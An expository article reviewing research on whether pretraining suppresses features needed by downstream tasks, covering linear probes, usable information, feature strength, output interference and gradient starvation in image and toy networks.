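# Whether Pretraining Can Suppress Features That Later Tasks Need

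## Pretraining, transfer and the claim that useful features can be lost

Transfer learning is the practice of training a neural network on one task and reusing it for another. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights arranged in layers, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. The first phase of training, called pretraining, usually uses a large general dataset. The later task, called the downstream task, often has little data. By 2020 researchers routinely started vision systems from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and language systems from networks pretrained on text. Pretraining sometimes helps greatly and sometimes barely. Sometimes it leaves a network worse at the downstream task than one that had no pretraining, which is called negative transfer.

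*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) introduces Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images that each show a single object with a color, a shape and a texture, such as a striped red triangle. The dataset includes every combination of ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures. A network that first learns to name an object's color might later be needed to name its shape. Color, shape and texture are features, meaning properties of the input that some function of the input computes, so the triangle has its shape whether or not any network computes it.

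When the network receives an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the image. The last step is usually a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the final list for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, write the whole network as f(x) = γᵀφ(x; θ), where φ is the part that produces the final representation, θ is the weights inside that part, and γ is the linear classifier.

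Of the several ways to get shape out of the color network, the one that takes the least computation is to freeze θ, discard the old classifier and train a new γ on images labeled by shape. The new classifier is called a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) defines it for any layer as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's representation, W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training the probe never alters the network, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. A linear probe can therefore be used to measure a layer as well as to adapt a network. If it classifies the shape of new images with 80% accuracy, then shape can be decoded from that layer with 80% accuracy.

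Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training θ itself on the shape images. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the shape images. It is the baseline for judging whether the color pretraining helped.

### The 2020 claim and its premises

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on one feature and then decoded the others from frozen layers. Features that the task did not use were generally suppressed, meaning that they were less decodable than from the same network before training, though still decodable above chance. In their conclusion, Hermann and Lampinen suggested more broadly that practitioners should not assume a network will use, or even represent, the features relevant to a label. They wrote that this "may help explain shortcut learning, and the variable benefits of pretraining", because pretraining may suppress features that downstream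 tasks need.

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions where the model must work. A core feature still predicts the label when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere. It had relied on location, the shortcut feature, instead of shape, the core feature. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift, and robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy under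 such a shift.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that make a network likely to use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. If every triangle in a training set is red and every circle is blue, color and shape are equally predictive of the label, and a network can label every training example correctly from color alone.

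The 2020 paper contains no test of the transfer half of its suggestion. Decoding shape from a frozen color network is already a small case of transfer by linear probe, but Hermann and Lampinen did not fine-tune any network on a second task, and so they did not measure what a suppressed feature costs once the weights can move again. What they offered about pretraining is a conjecture, and they worded it as one. Spelled out, it needs three premises:

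1. Pretraining weakens or omits some features.
2. Some downstream tasks need those features.
3. Adaptation with limited data does not restore them.

Each premise can fail separately. The color network may retain shape as a by-product of finding the object. Or the downstream task may be to sort warm colors from cold ones, in which case losing shape is harmless. The third premise, that fine-tuning cannot restore what was lost, is the least obvious. Fine-tuning might well restore shape information with a million labeled shapes, but it might not with a hundred. Yang and colleagues assert this premise for small target datasets. Their argument assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and therefore just recombines quantities the pretrained network already computes. The argument does not apply when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot.

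If all three premises hold, the color network will do worse on shape than it would have done had pretraining kept the shape features intact. It could still do better than a network trained from scratch, which has only the same hundred images and starts without the edge and outline detectors that color pretraining may have left behind. To conclude that transfer is negative, one must also assume that losing the shape features hurts more than the rest of pretraining helps.

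The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Yang and colleagues compare the pretrained network with one trained directly on unlimited data from the target task, which shows whether pretraining supplied everything the task could use. But a practitioner with a hundred images needs to know whether pretraining beats the available alternatives.

### What a layer contains and what can be read from it

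One way to state the first premise is that the color network discards information about shape. Each layer computes its representation only from the layer before it, so anything that can be predicted from the later representation can also be predicted from the earlier one. This is the data processing inequality. For a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y, it states that I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is Shannon's mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. If X is the image and Y and Z are successive layers, the later layer cannot contain more information about the image, or about the object's shape, than the earlier one.

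But information can be present without being easy to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw hexadecimal code. The printout has at least as much information as the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize a lion from it. They also measured this difference in ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. A linear probe on the raw pixels named the wrong class for 99% of validation images, while a probe on the last block of layers was wrong for 31%. The layers could not have added information about the class, but they made far more of it accessible to a linear classifier. Some of this effect occurs even without training. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

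Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this observation into a definition. Fix a class V of permitted readers, for example all linear classifiers. Then the information about shape S that a representation Z offers to that class is

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z).

The first term is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve when guessing the shape without seeing Z, and the second is the lowest when the reader sees Z. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. With ten equally common shapes, the first term is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the best linear reader of Z still has an average surprise of 3.32 bits, Z contains no information about the shape that a linear reader can use. If the average falls to 1.32 bits, Z contains 2 bits of usable information.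 When V includes every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, and the data processing inequality holds. For narrower classes, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same framework to learned representations, which cannot have more Shannon information about a label than the input has but can have more usable information.

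In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) give a second reason to prefer usable information, which is that Shannon information between input and representation is degenerate when the network is deterministic, as most are. They instead train a small network to read the representation and subtract its loss on test images from the initial uncertainty.

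The inequality implies that once information about shape is gone from the fourth layer, a fifth layer that reads only the fourth cannot recover it. This limit does not apply to fine-tuning, because the inequality describes a network with fixed weights and fine-tuning changes them. The pixels still contain the triangle, so the early layers can extract its shape again if their weights can change. Experiments are needed to show whether they will do so from a hundred images.

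### Missing, weak, nonlinear or unused

If the color network does badly on a shape task, at least four different conditions could be responsible, and papers on the subject often don't distinguish between them.

Shape may be missing, meaning that training directly on shape would have built the feature but training on color did not. Detecting this takes a second network, trained from scratch on shape with plenty of images. In the notation above, direct training chooses both θ and γ for the shape task, whereas the probe takes θ from pretraining and chooses only γ. Shape is missing if the directly trained network succeeds while every probe on the color network stays near chance, which is one in ten for ten shapes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, calls such an upper reference point a "skyline". Without one, a low probe score is hard to interpret, because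 the images may be too poor for any network to score higher.

Shape may also be present but weak, in which case the probe beats chance but falls well short of the skyline. Determining whether pretraining weakened it requires probing the same network before training. Belinkov stresses how much such probes can recover from random weights. A shape accuracy of 50% indicates suppression if the untrained network gave 70%, but enhancement if it gave 30%. The number of images used to train the probe also matters, because a weak signal that a probe detects with 100,000 labeled images may be undetectable with a hundred, which may be all the downstream task provides.

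A third possibility is that shape is present in a form that no linear classifier can extract. For example, the final layer might have two units, each either on or off, that always agree for triangles and always differ for circles. Neither unit is useful alone, and no weighted sum of the two separates triangles from circles, but together they determine the shape exactly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which total information is high but linearly usable information is low. Researchers can test for this by replacing the linear probe with a small network that has a hidden layer and checking whether accuracy jumps.

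That test has a known weakness, because a flexible probe may learn to compute the feature itself. Belinkov describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes of individual words. They train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorize, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to keep most of their score after the subtraction, while nonlinear ones tend not to. Other researchers in Belinkov's review argue for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information present. Both positions are defensible because they concern different quantities. For transfer, the relevant probe is the kind of model that the adaptation method will train.

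Finally, shape may be decodable but unused, meaning that it has no effect on the network's output. This is fine in a network that names colors, but it is a fault in one that is supposed to name shapes and answers "triangle" because the object is red. A probe can't detect this fault because it measures what the representation contains, not what the output depends on. Detecting it requires an intervention, and the simplest is to change the input by showing the network blue triangles. Another is to delete the feature from the representation and observe the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used this approach and found that language models do not necessarily rely on a property just because a probe decodes it well. However, the deletion has to remove only that feature. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), deleting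 random directions affected the main task more than the older removal method did, a problem that two more precise methods avoided.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made the first serious challenge to the 2020 claim in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, arguing that a feature can be unused without being suppressed. They trained networks on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, both of which matched the label perfectly. On test images where the halves disagreed, the networks' predictions matched the top half, and accuracy on the worst-affected group was 0%. Judged by their answers alone, the networks seemed to have lost the bottom-half feature. But when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a linear classifier trained on balanced data could decode it from the frozen representation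 with high accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that one can construct cases, as Hermann and Lampinen did, in which training suppresses a predictive feature. They argue, however, that in many practical cases the core feature is there and the final classifier gives it too little weight.

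## How training on one task weakens features that task does not use

The constructed cases that Kirichenko and colleagues concede are the clearest evidence that suppression happens, because the experimenter decides which features the task needs. Hermann and Lampinen used two sets of constructed images. In Trifeature, color, shape and texture vary independently, so an object's color does not predict its shape. The other set, Navon, uses a design from the psychologist David Navon in which a large letter is made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

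### Decoding before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks from random weights to name one target feature. They used ResNet-50 and an older image network, AlexNet, which has convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The training images left out three values of each feature. For example, a network trained to name colors might never see a square, a triangle or a circle in training, then be tested on naming the colors of those shapes in the validation images. Seven values per feature remained in Trifeature, where a random guess is right 14.3% of the time, and 23 remained in Navon, where it is right 4.3% of the time.

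They then froze the network and trained linear probes on its upper layers, one for each feature, including those that training had never rewarded. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the most accurate. Finally, they repeated the probing on the network as it was before training.

Probes decoded features surprisingly well even from untrained networks, whose weights were all random. They decoded color perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape was harder to decode, and texture harder still. On the Navon images, probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%, still far above the 4.3% expected by chance.

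In both architectures and on both datasets, training raised accuracy for the target feature unless it was already at its ceiling. Accuracy for the other features fell below the untrained level but stayed above chance. In AlexNet, accuracy for these other features was highest in the last convolutional layer and declined through the fully connected layers. It also declines there in the untrained AlexNet, so the architecture causes some of the loss in late layers, whatever the task.

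Suppression does not require a narrow layer, since irrelevant features also became less decodable in the final layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes, to just 29 units for Trifeature, and they left the influence of width as an open question. Probes that penalized large weights too heavily cannot easily explain the loss either, because the 36 probe settings included some with no penalty.

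Researchers can also compare whole representations by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. In one such comparison, a network trained on shape resembled an untrained network more than it resembled one trained on color or texture. By this measure, training on color leaves a network further from a good shape representation than it was with random weights. The measure is a crude guide to transfer, however, because a feature that is easy to extract can dominate it even when a harder one is present.

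### Suppressed or merely ignored

Researchers already disagreed in 2020 about what happens to information that a task does not need. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that networks first fit the labels and then, once the training error is small, spend most of their training compressing the input, meaning that the mutual information between a layer and the input falls. If so, a network trained on color should gradually lose information about shape. But other researchers had decoded properties unrelated to an object's category from networks trained to categorize natural images, which suggests that training leaves information about those properties intact.

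Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced much of the reported compression to the choice of activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The original experiments used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Shannon information is degenerate in a deterministic network, so the experimenters estimated it by sorting each unit's activity into 30 bins, which the network itself does not use. Saxe and colleagues analyzed a single tanh unit that receives a random number multiplied by a weight w. As w grows from zero, the activity spreads over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost every input pushes the activity close to −1 or 1, so nearly all of it lands in the two end bins and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. The more widely used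 ReLU function, max(0, x), has no upper limit, and networks that used it showed no compression phase.

In the same work, however, Saxe and colleagues divided the input into a part that the task needed and a part that it did not. Information about the irrelevant part fell while the network learned the task, not in a later phase, even though total information about the input rose. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Gabrié and colleagues, which also found that ReLU networks can compress when a task has both relevant and irrelevant information. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence for a general compression phase inconclusive and finds that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalization. For transfer, total information matters less than whether the network keeps the particular feature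 that the next task needs. A network trained on color can lose information about shape while its layers gain information about the image as a whole.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps distinguish suppressing a feature from ignoring it. If training on color ignored shape, shape should stay about as decodable as it was with random weights. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments it became less decodable, and they concluded that networks actively suppress unused features. The drop is well supported, but decoding can't establish that the suppression is active. Training on color changes filters that shape also depended on, so shape could become less decodable as a side effect, even if nothing in the color task favors removing it.

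Kleinman and colleagues tracked this loss of information during training, using their measure of usable information. Their main task gives a network the proportions of red and green squares in a checkerboard and the colors of a left and a right target. The network must pick the side whose target matches the checkerboard's dominant color, so it has to work out that color but outputs only the side. After training, the last layer of a small ReLU network held about 1 bit of usable information on the side, the maximum possible, and approximately none on the color. The layer that practitioners most often reuse can therefore lack even a feature that the answer depends on.

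In a second experiment, Kleinman and colleagues numbered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained an 18-layer ResNet only to predict whether an image's class was odd or even. Usable information about the ten classes rose early in training, even though the network was never given labels for them, and then fell at around epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This loss came later than the one Saxe and colleagues saw, and it more closely resembles Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account. It also implies that a network from the middle of training would be a better frozen starting point for the ten-class task than the finished one.

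A feature that is irrelevant to the current task may persist if earlier training made it prominent. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the checkerboard network to report color and then retrained it to report the side, the final representation kept some of its earlier structure, and the network generalized worse than one without the color training.

### Strong and weak features in the same network

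A feature can also end up weak when the training task does need it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks with a separate output for each of several independent features, so that no feature could substitute for another. In the simplest case, the input is a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of a single input, A, and the hard feature is (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 when an odd number of those four other inputs are 1. A network with four hidden layers learned to compute both features perfectly on new inputs.

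To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, they asked how much of the last hidden layer's variation the feature accounts for:

R²_f = 1 − E‖W_f f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

Here f(x) is the value of the feature for input x, φ(x) is the representation with its average subtracted, and E is the average over inputs. W_f is the linear map that best predicts the representation from the feature, fitted on one set of inputs and tested on another. A linear probe does the reverse, predicting the feature from the representation. It may do so without error even when the feature predicts almost none of the variation in the representation.

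In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. A linear probe could decode the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learned it almost immediately in training. Yet its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the hard feature accounted for more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller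 than with simultaneous training, though it did not disappear.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Take exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute it as "at least one is on, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate quantities, so a network that mixes them produces patterns of activity that the feature's final value predicts poorly. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the hard feature's inputs. A large gap remained when they trained the easy and hard features simultaneously. It vanished only when they used this broader measure and also trained the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance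 than the easy one.

Frequency had a similar effect. A feature present in a tenth of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network output both with perfect accuracy. Adding more easy features to the training task also reduced the variance of the others. A large pretraining dataset has many common, simple properties and a long tail of rare ones, so a feature that matters to a specialized downstream task could easily be among the weak ones, even if pretraining taught it well. This extrapolates from small synthetic tasks, though Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work on ResNets trained on ImageNet with broadly compatible results.

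Deeper networks had larger gaps, while width made little difference. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, could even slightly favor the hard feature with certain optimizers, but only once training had fully converged. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, simpler features generally dominated the layer just before the output, and features that came earlier in the output sequence tended to take up more variance.

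The most striking exception came from image networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained to name an object's color, shape and texture all at once. In ordinary convolutional networks, color took up most of the variance in the final pooling layer, as expected for a feature that a single pixel can reveal. In ResNets, shape did instead, even though they also learned color first and shape last. Color briefly took up more of the variance in their representations before shape overtook it.

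Unlike ordinary convolutional networks, ResNets have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these connections may favor features that require information from a large area of the image, as shape does. This explanation is tentative, and adding residual connections to the networks that read lists of zeros and ones did not produce a reversal. The ResNets' shape bias also depended on the task and the images. It weakened when each feature had two possible labels instead of ten, and a bias toward color and texture replaced it when every image also contained two irrelevant objects. A feature's difficulty alone therefore does not predict whether it will be weak. The reversal is compatible with the earlier suppression result for ResNet-50, because it concerns the relative strength of features that training rewarded, whereas Hermann and Lampinen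 measured what happened to features that training did not reward.

### Why a weak feature is harder to use

Weakening a feature can matter even if a probe can still read it perfectly. Suppose a representation has two units, one holding an easy feature as +1 or −1 and the other holding a hard feature as +s or −s, where s is its scale. With s = 0.1, the variances are 1 and 0.01, so the easy feature explains about 99% of the total variance and the hard feature about 1%. The sign of the second unit still gives the hard feature exactly.

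A linear readout must multiply the second unit by 1/s to output the hard feature as +1 or −1. As s falls from 1 to 0.1, this weight rises from 1 to 10. Training commonly adds a penalty proportional to the squared weight, which rises from 1 to 100. If training minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the squared weight, the best weight is s/(s² + λ), and the output is only s²/(s² + λ) of its proper size. With λ = 0.01, the output reaches 99% of its proper size when s = 1 but only 50% when s = 0.1. A weight of 10 would also multiply any noise in the unit by 10.

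Rescaling every unit to the same variance would fix this example, but only because the hard feature has a unit to itself. In the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the two features shared units, and rescaling a shared unit enlarges both together. Some common ways of simplifying a representation would discard the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, and remained at chance until they kept at least four directions.

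They also tested how this affects a new task by training new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the representations of networks that had learned both features. The classifiers were trained to predict a label that the easy and the hard feature indicated equally reliably, then tested on data in which only one of the two features still predicted it. When both features were unreliable predictors during training, the classifiers relied on them equally. As the features became more reliable, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

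The two-unit example suggests why. If both features always match the label, the representation is always (1, s) or (−1, −s), and gradient descent starting from zero weights can move the weights only along (1, s). The easy and hard features then contribute to the output in the ratio 1 to s², so with s = 0.1 the easy feature has a hundred times the influence. This happens even without a penalty on large weights. If the features often disagree, the classifier can learn from those examples how well each one predicts the label, and with enough data and training it gives them equal influence whatever their scale.

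This is the most direct evidence so far that an earlier training phase can bias a later one without removing anything. The representations contained both features, and the original network used both without error. However, the test covered only frozen representations and a label that either feature could predict. If the new task depended on the hard feature alone, a classifier could learn to use it given enough extra examples, but it would need larger weights and be more sensitive to noise.

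### How training other outputs can weaken a feature

None of these experiments isolates what reduces a feature's strength. To isolate the cause, *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) uses a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input x has 16 features, each present 10% of the time with a random magnitude between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses them into four hidden numbers, h = Ex, and reconstructs all 16 as ReLU(Uh + b). Each column of the encoder E determines how one feature contributes to the hidden numbers, so the column's length directly measures that feature's strength.

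Samanta and colleagues set the length of feature B's column to 0.2 and placed another feature, A, in exactly the opposite direction, so that the two shared a single axis. With the encoder fixed, they trained the network to reconstruct its inputs, then added a penalty that pushed B's output towards zero until it almost vanished. They measured how well the output still separated inputs with B from inputs without it using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B scores higher than one without (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.504, but restoring only the bias of B's output to its earlier value raised it to 0.820, so the hidden numbers still contained B even though it had become unused. When they instead let the encoder train during the suppression, at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias did not help, and the AUROC was 0.501.

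To find the cause of the difference, they took 30 networks with silenced B outputs, unfroze the encoders and continued training in three ways. The first trained only the other 15 outputs, the second did the same but with B always absent from the input, and the third trained only B's output, including the penalty. They then used linear and nonlinear probes to try to detect B in the hidden numbers.

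| Training after B's output was silenced | Length of B's column | Linear probe AUROC | Nonlinear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training only the other outputs shrank B's column to about an eightieth of its length and left a linear probe for B near chance, although no term in the loss concerned B's output. Training B's own output, with the penalty included, had a far milder effect. B's column shrank because shrinking it lowered the loss on the other outputs when B was in the input. In a version with the same loss and outputs but no B in the input, changing B's column could not lower the loss, and its length stayed the same. The linear probe still got worse, because the other features'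 columns changed and B became harder to pick out among them.

The explanation is interference. Sixteen features share four hidden numbers, so B's contribution spills into the reconstruction of the others. B is independent of them and cannot help to predict them, which makes it pure noise from their point of view. For a simplified network, Samanta and colleagues prove that the error on the other outputs is

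L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where v is B's contribution to the hidden numbers, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs and H records how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden space. Gradient descent on v shrinks B in every direction to which those outputs respond. In directions to which they do not respond, B costs nothing and stays as it was. Both sides of the older dispute have a place in this formula, since training suppresses an irrelevant feature where it interferes with the task and ignores it elsewhere.

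A nonlinear probe based on decision trees could still detect the weakened B, with a score of 0.718. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the hidden numbers' original typical size, that score dropped to 0.506, compared with 0.915 for the networks before the extra training. What remained of B was too weak to withstand a little noise, much like the feature stored at a small scale in the two-unit example.

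A network this small can show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Its features are independent by construction, whereas shape, color and texture are often correlated in real images, and training can keep a correlated feature because it helps with the other outputs. The proof also assumes that only B changes, while ordinary training changes the rest of the network too. Samanta and colleagues leave tests on real models to future work.

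The toy network is also unusually crowded, with fifteen outputs reading four hidden numbers, so B almost inevitably interferes with some of the outputs. In Hermann and Lampinen's ResNet-50, seven color outputs read 2,048 units. At most seven independent directions in that layer can affect the answer, and a shape signal in any of the others would not interfere with the color task. Interference with the outputs is therefore unlikely to be the only reason shape became less decodable there. Hermann and Lampinen also trained their networks with weight decay, which shrinks weights unless the task's gradient counteracts it, and color training may have overwritten early filters that shape relied on. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would show how much of the drop in shape decodability weight decay causes.

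## How an easy feature can keep a harder one from being learned

In the experiments so far, the features that became weaker were either irrelevant to the task or had their own output. In most real datasets, though, several features predict the same label. When all the triangles are red and all the circles are blue, as in the earlier example, a network that has learned color gains little by also computing shape.

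### How the training signal runs out

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, and the network outputs a score f(x). The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y f(x) is the margin. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The strength with which an example pushes on the network's weights is the steepness of the loss at that margin:

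1/(1 + e^m).

This is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. The margin depends on the total score, no matter which feature produced it. Once color has raised a red triangle's margin to 5, that image pushes on every weight about a seventy-fifth as hard as it did at the start, including the weights that might have come to detect corners.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analyzed a network with one hidden layer in which every example of a class contains one feature and only a fraction λ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Let α and β be a hidden unit's weights on the common and the rare feature, and z the unit's output weight. Then β grows at the rate

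β′ = λz / (1 + e^(z(α+β))).

As the network learns the common feature, α grows, which increases the denominator and slows learning of the rare feature. Suppose the rare feature appears in 10% of the class and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every example of that class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, that the network will then be at most 72% confident about an input containing only the rare feature.

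The effect is large in the two-unit representation from the previous section, which stores the easy feature as ±1 and the hard one as ±0.1. Suppose a linear classifier starts from zero weights and trains on the hard feature alone until the margin reaches 5. If both features are present and match the label, the same length of training produces a total margin of about 9.6, but the hard feature contributes less than 0.1 to that total. The hard feature's small scale slows its learning equally in both runs, so the drop from 5 to less than 0.1 is due to the easy feature, which fits the labels early and shrinks the gradient that would otherwise train the hard one.

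Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. They treat a very wide network as approximately linear in its weights and split the training data into independent directions, which they call features. Each feature has a strength s, which is larger when the feature is prominent in the data and agrees with the labels, and the trained network has a response z to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

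dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening feature 1 would leave the trained network less responsive to feature 2. They prove that this happens with two classes and two slightly coupled features when feature 1 is the stronger. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that this proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. It compares end points. The 2018 equation does show the shrinkage, but for a more restricted network.

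Pezeshki and colleagues also describe a case in which a tiny change in the data changes what a network learns. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

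If starvation is the cause, preventing margins from growing should help the neglected feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared output, a method they call spectral decoupling. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while an artificial color matched 80% to 90% of the training labels but only 10% of the test labels. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test images, and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray images. The penalized network had learned both shape and the color rule. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network and about what following the color rule would give. The researchers chose the penalty's strength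 using the test images, so the result shows what the method can do under favorable tuning.

Pezeshki and colleagues add that gradient starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the easy feature also works on new data. Starvation hurts transfer only when a later task needs the feature that the first task could do without.

### The same limit measured in bits

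Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, describe the competition without reference to any particular loss. If a network has already learned the features f₁ to f_(k−1), they define the signal for learning another feature as

signal(f_k) = I(Y; f_k | f₁, …, f_(k−1)).

This is conditional mutual information, the number of bits f_k adds about the label Y beyond what the earlier features provide. If color determines the label, shape adds zero bits, no matter how well it predicts the label by itself.

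The signals of all k features add up to I(Y; f₁, …, f_k), which cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of the labels. At least one feature must therefore have a signal of at most H(Y)/k. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, so if a network must learn ten features from such labels, at least one has a signal of at most 0.1 bits. This limit rises with richer labels but not with more images.

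Song and colleagues tested the idea with a small transfer experiment. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and a network learned to name the left one. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features to name the right one. They varied how often noise replaced the left digit and how often the right digit matched the left one's label. Showing the left digit more often lowered the later accuracy on the right digit, even though it did not change how well the right digit predicted the label. Across the settings, that accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the calculated signal.

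In the most extreme setting, the left digit was always visible and the right one was random. Features from a convolutional network trained on the left labels then gave 67.9% accuracy on the right digit, compared with 84.3% for the same architecture with untrained weights. Training had suppressed an irrelevant feature, an effect that Hermann and Lampinen reported three years later. Networks that learned from the same images without labels gave about 90% or more, so the training objective matters as well as the data.

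Conditional information explains why a network isn't rewarded for learning a redundant feature. If color and shape each fully determine the label, then once the network has learned one, the other has a signal of zero. But the formula doesn't predict which one the network will learn first, because it has no term for how hard a feature is to compute.

### Which feature wins

Hermann and Lampinen tested this with their Trifeature images. They paired the values of two features, for example by making every triangle red and every trapezoid orange, and left the third feature irrelevant. They then trained probes on images in which the features varied independently. Color was more decodable than shape when both determined the label, and shape was more decodable than texture when those two did. The results were the same for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the order matched how well probes could decode the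 features from untrained networks.

The losing feature sometimes ended up less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, and to texture in the last convolutional layer. Gradient starvation alone cannot explain this drop, because a weak training signal would leave the feature about as decodable as it was before training. Something else must also degrade it, such as weight decay, interference with the outputs or changes to filters that both features use.

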